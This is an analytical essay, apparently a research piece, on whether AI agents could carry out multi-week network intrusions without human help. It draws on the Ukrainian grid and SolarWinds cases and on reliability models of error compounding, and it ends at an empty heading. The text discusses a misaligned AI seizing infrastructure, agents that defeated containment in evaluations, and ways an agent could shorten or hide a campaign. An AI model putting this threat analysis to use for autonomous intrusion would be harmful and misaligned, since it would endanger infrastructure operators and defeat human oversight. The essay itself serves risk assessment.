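# The coherence and reliability of AI agents in multi-week network intrusions

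## What a long network intrusion involves and where AI agents could fail

An intrusion campaign is a sustained effort to enter an organisation's computer network, spread through it and reach an objective inside, such as copying confidential files or taking control of machinery. Campaigns against well-run networks have usually taken teams of people weeks or months. AI agents, meaning language models that operate software tools, can now do much of the work, but this doesn't show that they can do all of it for weeks without anyone checking, correcting or restarting them. To do that, an agent would have to keep its steps consistent with one another as well as carry out each one competently.

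### The stages of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, gives a widely used description of an intrusion campaign. It divides an intrusion into seven phases and calls the sequence a "kill chain", because a failure in any phase interrupts the whole intrusion. The first six phases end with the intruder able to operate a machine inside the network remotely. The seventh, "actions on objectives", covers everything afterwards, which may be most of the work in a campaign of several weeks. The ATT&CK catalogue, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is more detailed. It sorts the known behaviour of intruders by purpose, and the current version lists 15 purposes and 227 techniques for attacks on ordinary business networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

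A campaign generally begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target, often from public sources. The intruder then gains a foothold, the first machine or account they control inside the network. From there they explore the network and spread to other machines or accounts; this spread is called lateral movement. They also establish persistence, so that they keep access when a machine restarts, an employee changes a password or a defender closes one way in. Finally, they pursue their objective, which may be stealing data or what MITRE calls impact, the manipulation, interruption or destruction of systems. The order is loose, since intruders often secure persistence early and renew it later, and they explore throughout.

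Each stage depends on facts gathered in earlier ones. Information about a company's staff may determine which account gives the intruder a foothold. That account's access determines which part of the network the intruder can see, and what the intruder learns there determines where to go next. According to MITRE, reaching the objective "often requires exploring the network to find their target" and then passing through several systems and accounts. An error recorded in the first week can send the intruder to the wrong machine in the third, and correct information goes out of date as staff replace computers and change passwords.

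The dependence is especially strong where the objective is physical. Power stations and waterworks run on operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide an attack on such systems into two stages. In the first, which resembles espionage, the intruder enters, stays and learns how the plant works. In the second, the intruder uses that knowledge to develop and test an attack fitted to the site. A long gap may separate the two stages. The intruders who cut power to part of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the electricity companies' networks for months. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has kept access to some American infrastructure for years.

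Describing a campaign as a chain overstates how fragile it is. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate their model with a campaign of three attempts, in December, March and June. Defenders blocked the December attempt, but this didn't end the campaign, and in March the intruders returned with the same exploit (a means of using a software flaw) delivered in a new way. However, the defenders also learned from each attempt, and Hutchins and colleagues count any repetition by the intruder as a liability.

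The Lockheed Martin analysts distinguished these campaigns from viruses and worms because a person directed them. A worm spreads by itself but follows a fixed routine. Conventional attack automation has much the same limit. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in cybersecurity, reports that earlier tools largely execute predefined workflows and adapt only when people update them, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in. An agent can therefore take over the part of the job that used to require a person.

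### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next action. The model itself only turns text into text. Ordinary software called the scaffold runs the tools, stores notes and manages the loop. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the goal, some instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a program. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. A long task may take thousands of turns.

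The record has to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Weeks of work in a large network can produce far more text than that. The scaffold must then drop some of the record, move some to files the agent can search later, or replace some with a summary (called compaction). Anything the summary omits no longer affects the model's choices unless the agent looks it up.

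A larger context window helps only partly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes long context, which is a property of the model and the machines that run it, from long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available many steps or sessions later. An agent can have a very large window but no useful long-term memory if every session starts with no information from earlier ones.

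Testing the model alone therefore misses many failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a class of failures that arise in the agent's loop, even when each output looks plausible by itself. The agent picks the wrong tool, relies on an outdated note, skips a check, repeats a failed action without limit or asks for help too late.

### Coherence and reliability

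Coherence means keeping the goal, the plan and the record of facts consistent over a long task. *Vending-Bench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure coherence separately from skill, using an agent that runs a simulated vending machine. Performance often deteriorated over long runs. Every sub-task is very simple, so a lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain a collapse late in the run.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown related trouble. *MerchantBench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated online shop, found a substantial gap between them and human operators. Its traces suggest that some agents intervened in the shop less and less and stopped following up on their earlier decisions, which the paper calls a loss of operational coherence. It uses "strategic coherence" for decisions that keep serving the long-term objective and for a policy that changes as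 evidence accumulates. Adaptation belongs in the definition for intrusions as well, because an intruder who keeps following a plan after evidence from the network has shown it to be wrong is not acting coherently. Loss of coherence can also be hard to see while it happens, because drift progresses subtly (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

Reliability is the probability that an agent completes a task of a given kind and length. Pan and colleagues use the engineering definition, by which a reliable system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Reliability measured over an hour in a quiet test network is weak evidence of reliability over a month in a defended one.

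*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm a failure does. It measures all of these separately from average success. Its score for consistent outcomes on a task, for example, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in this broader reliability. The tasks were not intrusions and the models predate those of late 2026, but the result is a reason not to infer an agent's reliability from its best performances.

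An agent can be coherent without being reliable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 300 office computers run an outdated program. One agent works floor by floor for three days without losing its place or straying from the task, but it misreads the version number on one computer in twenty. It is coherent, but its list has about fifteen errors. Another agent reads every version number correctly but keeps losing its list. It abandons its plan, starts again, checks some floors four times and spends an afternoon on the printers. This agent is reliable but not coherent, since the wasted work does little harm here and it still produces the right list in nineteen runs out of twenty. The same behavior would be riskier in an intrusion, because every repeated visit gives the defenders another chance to notice.

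### Human-assisted and unaided operation

In a human-assisted campaign, people supply some of the coherence and reliability. An operator can throw out a false finding, remind the agent of the objective, restart it after a crash, or stop it before a risky step. A campaign is unaided if nobody does any of this after the launch, regardless of who launched it. For example, an agent that a government launches and then leaves alone for a month is working unaided.

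Criminals and states can supply human help to AI agents. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Agents automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. People still made the critical decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, and IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* calls the system semi-autonomous. The percentage doesn't show how far the agents would have got alone. If the human share included rejecting bad results, the whole campaign could have failed without it.

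An organisation also has advantages that a lone operator lacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points to its ability to keep operating through failures and pass on what it has learned. Zhang also says that a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts.

In some scenarios, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes control of power grids or other infrastructure against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. This would be harder than an intrusion with human help, because no operator would correct the AI's mistakes and anyone who noticed them would be trying to stop it. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents defeated their containment or affected real systems, with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off. Seizing and holding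 infrastructure would probably take a much longer effort, and success with human help is weak evidence that an agent could manage that effort alone.

An agent working without human help loses one of engineers' usual remedies for error. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its own reasoning and refers the matter to a person. An unaided agent can stop, but it has nobody to ask. A second agent could check its work and would presumably catch some errors, but not all of them. Pan and colleagues also report experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so the checker could accept the same false result as the agent it was checking.

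AI agents have quickly become able to carry out more of an intrusion on their own. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems could not reliably execute long attack sequences because they lost track of the state of the operation and needed human help to recover from simple errors. In April, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete simulated 32-step intrusions without human intervention. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so the result does not establish how agents would perform over weeks in a well-run network. Time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, do not establish this either.

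### Six possible sources of failure

An unaided agent could fall short in a long campaign for any of six reasons:

1. The campaign may demand more hours of active work, over more weeks, than the agent can sustain.
2. Small error rates may add up until a campaign of many steps almost never reaches its end.
3. The agent may report findings that it did not obtain, such as a password that does not work, and then build on them.
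4. It may lose track of the goal, the plan or the facts as its record outgrows the context window.
5. It may not learn enough about the particular network it has entered, much of which no public source describes.
6. It may make an irrecoverable error, after which the campaign cannot continue as it was, for instance because the defenders have expelled the intruder.

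## Months of elapsed time and hours of actual work

Published accounts of intrusions usually give their length in months of calendar time. They rarely give operator hours, the hours of active human work in a campaign. An operator who spends an hour sending a message, waits nine days for a reply and spends another hour acting on it has used nine days of calendar time and two operator hours. An unaided agent has to get more steps right when a campaign takes more operator hours, and has to keep its notes usable and its access working for longer when it takes more calendar time.

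Much of an intrusion's elapsed time can pass with nobody at a keyboard. Intruders wait for an employee to open an attachment, for a maintenance window in which a change will take effect, or for a superior to approve the next step. They go home at night, and sometimes they stay quiet on purpose. They may also be building tools or attacking other organisations, but only tool-building for the campaign counts towards its operator hours.

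### The Ukrainian grid attack of 2015

The attack on Ukraine's electricity companies is unusually well documented, but investigators disagree about when it began. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, dates it from late March 2015, when an electricity company in western Ukraine received phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful file. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the likely first access as early as May 2014, 575 days before the power went out, which more than doubles the length of the attack but adds very little known work. However, the May 2014 email to one of the companies was part of a campaign against the state railway administration, and may have had nothing to do with a plan to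 cut the power.

*When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the attack into 17 steps and gives each a date range. To get in, the intruders needed employees to open an attachment and allow it to run, which the report dates only to sometime between May 2014 and June 2015. Between June and December, the intruders collected passwords, explored the office networks and crossed into the operational technology. They also developed firmware, the software built into a device, that would disable communications equipment at the substations. The report gives all of these steps the same six-month range, so readers can't tell whether the intruders worked every day or one day a week.

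The intruders spent some of that time learning to operate the three companies' control systems, each of which was different. SANS and E-ISAC consider this long reconnaissance the intruders' strongest capability, ahead of their tools and expertise. They are also highly confident that the intruders tested the attack beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

The intruders probably had other work too. Booz Allen connects the power cuts to attacks on Ukrainian television, railway and mining companies, several of them in the same months. In the television case, the intruders had access by May 2015 and destroyed data on 24 and 25 October, when Ukraine was holding elections. If they chose the date for the election, they spent part of those five months waiting for it.

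The final attack took a few hours on 23 December. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account that relies on interviews with company staff, the intruders struck the three companies within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power. The account says "multiple external humans" opened the breakers, which is the closest thing to official evidence of the team's size. It makes a lone operator very unlikely, at least on the day, but doesn't show how many people were on the team.

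Booz Allen classifies 12 of the 17 steps as wholly or partly hands-on work. The other five relied on an employee's click, malware, a timer or automated telephone calls. This count doesn't measure time, since a step could have taken ten minutes or two months.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders entered the network of an American software company and hid a backdoor, a concealed way in, inside updates to its Orion product, which customers then installed. Investigators also revised this campaign's start date as they learned more. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, gives 4 September for the first access and 12 September for the first test. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that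 the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, which means they had been there since about January 2019.

The later dates are more certain. The intruders began inserting the backdoor into Orion on 20 February 2020, and customers began to receive it in late March. The intruders removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June, and the company learned of the intrusion on 12 December. By then the campaign had lasted 15 months on the first timeline and about 23 months on the revised one.

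Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) breaks down a small part of this time, the roughly six weeks between the backdoor's delivery and hands-on work in customers' networks, which probably began in May. The intruders designed the backdoor to lie dormant for at least two weeks after it arrived. Microsoft estimates that they then spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools and servers. It also found that they had prepared their tools separately for each machine, which it calls "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries".

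Nobody outside the group knows how many people this took. The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in a television interview that "certainly more than 1,000" engineers had probably worked on the attacks, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (Route Fifty, 2021) reports that he later gave a Senate committee much the same number. Microsoft inferred the figure from the engineering it thought the attack required.

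There are reasons to doubt Smith's estimate. According to the same broadcast, quoted in Gruber (2021), the rewritten code in Orion came to 4,032 lines, or about four lines for each engineer. This comparison is unfair to Smith, because it leaves out the servers, the testing and all the work inside victims' networks. But there were fewer victims than early reports suggested. Although up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them.

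Even if the headcount is right, the total hours could vary widely. A thousand engineers who each contributed one 40-hour week would have worked 40,000 hours, or 400 for each of 100 victims, which is believable. A thousand engineers working full time for a year, at 1,800 hours each, would have worked 1.8 million hours, or 18,000 per victim. That is hard to believe for a campaign whose hands-on work in customers' networks probably began only in May 2020.

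### What dwell time measures

Dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection, is the most widely quoted statistic on the length of intrusions, and people often mistake it for the time the job takes. The usual source is Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, which compiles it from its own investigations of targeted attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for nearly 400 days.

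Zhang reports how Mandiant's cases spread around the median:

| Dwell time in 2025 | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 42% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 27% |
| 6 months to a year | 6% |
| More than a year | 6% |

About three in five of these intrusions were therefore discovered within a month. Campaigns as long as the two above are unusual but not extremely rare.

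Dwell time does not measure labour. The count starts at entry, so it leaves out earlier research and tool-building, which Zhang notes may leave few traces or none. It then includes every night and idle week until somebody notices the intrusion, which may be long before or long after the intruder has finished. An intruder who copies the files in one afternoon and goes unnoticed for months has a long dwell time but very few operator hours. A ransomware gang ends its dwell time by revealing itself when it demands money.

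Kutscher thinks the rise in dwell time from 11 days to 14, for example, probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. That would lengthen dwell time even if intruders did no extra work.

The statistic is also an imperfect measure of detection, because it excludes intrusions that nobody has found and the entry date is sometimes a guess. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they find an intruder who arrived a year ago, they no longer have a record of the arrival.

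### Operator hours in a six-month campaign

Investigators see what happened on the victims' machines and not who was at work in the intruders' offices, so operator hours have to be estimated. Take a campaign of six months, or 26 weeks, against a single organisation. A simple formula is:

operator hours = people × 26 weeks × 40 hours × share of working time spent on this target

The total includes research on the target, planning, tools made for this campaign and hands-on work. It leaves out training, management and tools the team already had. The team sizes in the table below fall within Zhang's categories: a single actor or cluster of up to four people, a group of about four to twelve, and a specialised organisation of twelve to thirty. Zhang based these categories on research into terrorist organisations, so the sizes are plausible but are not measurements of intrusion teams. The shares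 of working time are guesses. They should probably be well below 100%, since the intruders in the Ukrainian case were apparently attacking other sectors in the same months.

| Case | People | Share of time | Operator hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team, mostly waiting | 3 | 10% | 312 |
| Medium team, part-time | 8 | 25% | 2,080 |
| Large team, half-time | 20 | 50% | 10,400 |

A six-month campaign could therefore take from about 300 to about 10,000 operator hours. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of working time that operators spend on the campaign. For the team of eight, raising that share from 10% to 50% increases the total from 832 hours to 4,160. A campaign that had a much larger team or needed many new tools could exceed this range.

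Six months is 4,368 hours. One agent working day and night at human speed could do the small team's work in 13 days and the medium team's in 87. To do the large team's work within six months, it would have to work faster than a person or share the work with other agents.

Some of the work has to be done in sequence, because later stages depend on what the intruder learned in earlier ones. In Ukraine, the intruders had to identify the equipment at the substations before they could write firmware for it. Other work can be done in parallel. Twenty workers can read twenty batches of stolen documents, or prepare tools for twenty machines, without waiting for one another. In Ukraine, a different operator could have handled each of the three electricity companies.

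Suppose that 240 of the medium team's 2,080 hours must be done in sequence and the other 1,840 can be divided perfectly among agents. Twenty agents, each ten times as fast as a person, would need 24 hours for the sequential work and about 9 for the rest, or 33 hours in all. Using 200 agents would save only another 8 hours, because the sequential work would still take 24. In practice the saving would be smaller, since the agents would have to share findings and avoid interfering with one another.

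These 33 hours don't include waiting. If the campaign also contains 60 days of waiting that the agents can't shorten, it takes a little over 61 days, instead of 182 for the human team. If the agents are only twice as fast as people, the work takes about seven days and the campaign takes about 67. So once agents are doing the work, waiting accounts for most of the campaign's length, and the agents' exact speed makes little difference to it.

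By the same reasoning, the 2,080 operator hours cover more than one task. Much of that time may go to short, largely unrelated jobs, and an agent that could do each of them might still fail at the 240 hours of interdependent work.

### Which delays faster work would remove

AI will probably remove most of the delay from some intrusions. Sygnia, an incident-response company, has reported an AI-run intrusion compressed into 72 hours. Criminals have also reduced delays by organising themselves better. Some groups break into networks and hand the access to others, who carry out the damaging part. According to Kutscher, the median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. AI may have played little part in this change, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025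 the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI.

For long campaigns, it depends on what the intruders are waiting for:

| Delay | Effect of using AI agents |
|---|---|
| Nights, weekends and work on other targets | Mostly disappears, given enough computing power |
| Approval from superiors | Disappears if the agent answers to nobody |
| Choosing victims and reading stolen material | Shrinks a great deal |
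| Building tools | Programming shrinks, but testing on physical equipment shrinks less |
| Waiting for an employee to act | Changes little, though the agent may find another way in |
| Waiting for a software release or maintenance window | Unchanged |
| Deliberate quiet | Unchanged, unless the agent accepts a greater risk of detection |
| Waiting for a political date | Unchanged |

This suggests that agents in the intruders' place could have cut much of the month of preparation, but little of the two quiet weeks, that came before hands-on work began in the networks of SolarWinds' customers. They also couldn't have made customers install the update sooner. About a month passed between the first insertion of the backdoor and its delivery to customers, and agents would still have depended on SolarWinds' releases.

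Working hours are harder to classify. Microsoft found that the SolarWinds intruders placed their tools on victims' machines between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC. Agents could have worked through the night if those were just the intruders' office hours, but would have had a reason to keep the same hours if the intruders were trying to blend in with activity on the victims' networks.

Waiting for an employee is less of an obstacle than the Ukrainian case suggests, because intruders now have quicker ways in. Email phishing accounted for only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Exploits of software flaws, which often require no action from an employee, accounted for 32%. Another 11% began with voice phishing, in which the intruder talks to an employee and may get an answer within minutes. An agent that can use these routes could avoid much of the wait at the start of a campaign, but it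 might still have to wait for staff or scheduled changes later.

An agent could probably write the firmware used in the Ukraine attack much faster than the people who wrote it, but testing it might still take time. SANS and E-ISAC think the intruders had their own devices to test it on. An unaided agent would have to buy the same models and find someone to connect them, or use the firmware untested.

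The claim therefore looks right for a quick theft from a poorly defended company, but too strong for espionage or an attack on infrastructure. Agents could plausibly cut a six-month campaign to two months, though the 60 days of waiting in the example above could easily be 20 or 120. The shorter campaign wouldn't necessarily be easy for an agent, even though the agent would be idle for most of it. After waiting three weeks for a software release, it would have to resume the plan from notes that may be out of date.

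## How small error rates add up over a long campaign

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks. The simplest model assumes that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each one right with the same probability p, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single error ruins the task. Then

success = p^n

A 200-step task succeeds 13% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each step has a 99.9% chance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent with a per-step success rate of p can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps at a chosen overall success rate s. For an overall success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%.

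These results depend heavily on what counts as a step. Booz Allen divided the Ukrainian grid attack into 17 steps. If each had a 99% chance of success, all 17 would succeed 84% of the time. An agent carrying out the same attack might take 2,000 turns, and with a 99% chance of success on each turn, it would get through all of them about twice in a billion attempts. Neither figure is a forecast. Getting 99% of turns right is much easier than getting 99% of Booz Allen's steps right, because many turns only open a file.

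### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by using time instead of steps. In his model an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that if it hasn't failed yet, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. The minutes are those a skilled human would need, and the agent itself may work faster. Success then declines with task length in the way that radioactivity declines with time, and each agent has a half-life, T_50, which is the length of task it completes half the time. For a task of length t,

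success = 0.5^(t / T_50)

Setting success equal to q and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

T_q = T_50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have these horizons at other success rates:

| Success rate | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | Just under 24 minutes |

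Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so this agent would complete a 54-hour task 25% of the time. It would complete the 240 hours of interdependent work in the medium team's campaign from the previous section about 0.2% of the time. To complete that work 80% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of about 750 hours.

Ord proposed the model because it roughly fitted data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

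### Comparing the formula with measured horizons

The formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. The formula worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in an analysis METR published in March 2026. Its 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes implied an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but the measured figure was only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

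Some of this mismatch comes from the measurement. METR fits a smooth curve to each model's results, and occasional failures on very easy tasks make that curve too shallow, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one. Errors in estimating how long humans need for the tasks have a similar effect. A rough correction for those errors gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. From that 50% horizon, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 27 minutes, which is still about twice the corrected figure.

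The rest probably comes mostly from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these.

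To see how this distorts the horizons, suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on 35% of tasks and 32 hours on the other 65%, and its failure rate stays constant during each task. Its overall 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 65 minutes, because the hard tasks cause so many early failures. Both horizons are close to those METR measured for Opus 4.6.

Such an agent does better on long tasks than its 12-hour horizon suggests, because it can still complete the easy ones. It would complete 23% of 48-hour tasks, compared with 6% for an agent with a uniform 12-hour half-life. But this advantage disappears if the difficulty varies within each task. If 35% of the hours in every campaign were hard, and the agent had to succeed in every hour, its half-life would be 2.7 hours. A campaign in a large network probably contains both easy and hard work, so a horizon measured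 on separate tasks could overstate how far the agent would get.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. Another researcher, Gus Hamilton, had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard curve from survival analysis that adds one parameter, k, to the half-life model:

success = 0.5^((t / T_50)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. Hamilton's estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 4.1 hours and a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds. But it has about an 8% chance of completing the 240 hours of interdependent work, compared with 0.2% at k = 1. Ord warns that estimates of the 99% horizon are deeply uncertain, because METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives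 a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does.

Ord read the low values of k as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this doesn't follow. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curve, because agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao also proves that the curve is compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

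Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations, because differences between tasks make two attempts at the same task more likely to end the same way. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard declines within a task. In METR's newer data, the estimates for nine of the ten leading models indicated a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten estimates indicated a rise, so the direction remains unclear.

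### Catching and fixing errors

All of these models leave out an agent's ability to correct itself, except insofar as it already shows in the measured success rates. Suppose that the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and that it catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any harm. A step then ruins the task with probability e(1 − r), and

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

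For an agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps:

| Errors caught and fixed | Success over 200 steps | Success over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Almost never |
| 50% | 37% | Almost never |
| 90% | 82% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Catching 90% of errors raises the chance of success from 13% to 82%, the same as making a tenth as many errors. An agent that catches a fraction r of its errors can take about 1/(1 − r) times as many steps with the same chance of success. Raising r from 90% to 99% therefore lets it take ten times as many steps again, although it catches only nine more errors in every hundred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different model of recovery and also concludes that survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects its errors and recovers.

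Published recovery rates are well below 90%, though the clearest figures come from a weak model. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any. In the example above, recovering from 19% of errors would raise the success rate over 200 steps from 13% to 20%.

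*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from errors more often if they had already recovered from one in the same task. They recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% of those of the same type as the first. Among 727 runs with errors, the completion rate was 60% when the agent recovered from all of them, 18% when it recovered from only some and 21% when it recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was apparently no better than recovering from none, which makes sense if one remaining error is often enough to ruin a task. But about a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so some errors must be harmless. The e in the formula should therefore count only errors that would ruin the task if the agent didn't correct them.

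An agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it. A rejected password produces an error message, but a wrong guess about what a server is for may produce none. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much outside feedback matters. Six models answered the same questions repeatedly with a very large computing budget, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra budget raised scores by 15.5 percentage points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

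Even the 8.3 points may make the models look better than they are. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, even one it later replaced. When they counted only the first or last answer, the scores without feedback were lower on most of the tests. An intruder without human help must choose which answer to act on, and it won't always be able to tell from the network whether it chose correctly.

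The repair formula assumes that fixing an error takes no time and leaves no trace. It also leaves out irrecoverable errors.

### Whether one error makes another more likely

This section has so far treated each error as independent of earlier ones, but agents tend to fail more often after a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when an early coding agent running on GPT-4 tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed. This doesn't show that the first failure caused the later ones, since a difficult edit is likely to fail more than once. To test that, researchers have to insert errors into the agent's record themselves and check whether it then fails more often.

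Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary in which every word stood for a number. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet by turn 15, more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this part of the study, had at least one error.

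The researchers then rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct record, but all the models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

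The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This matters for campaigns because current agents generally reason this way.

Reasoning doesn't always remove the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and then asked them to solve the problem themselves. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. Telling models that the solution was wrong didn't eliminate the effect.

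The strongest models lost much less. Across four such sets, the effect of one wrong solution on GPT-5 ranged from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of about six. Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four points. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each set had only 10 to 21 problems and the wrong solutions came from other models. The test also differs from Sinha's because the wrong answer was to the same problem the model was trying to solve, which puts the model in much the same position as an agent returning to a failed attempt.

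*Pigeonholing* (2026) extended this work to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using spatial puzzles. When the conversation already contained two wrong answers, the model's accuracy on each puzzle correlated only moderately (0.52) with its usual accuracy on that puzzle. Errors could therefore mislead the model even on puzzles it normally got right, but the correlation doesn't show how much its accuracy fell overall.

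A longer task can also make its early steps harder before any error has occurred. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning enabled, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model did 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The drop was 31 percentage points for a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

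When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and set the second half as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about that of a short task. Splitting a campaign into shorter tasks might help in the same way, but an unaided agent would have to check for itself that each intermediate result was correct.

### Whether compounding rules out long campaigns

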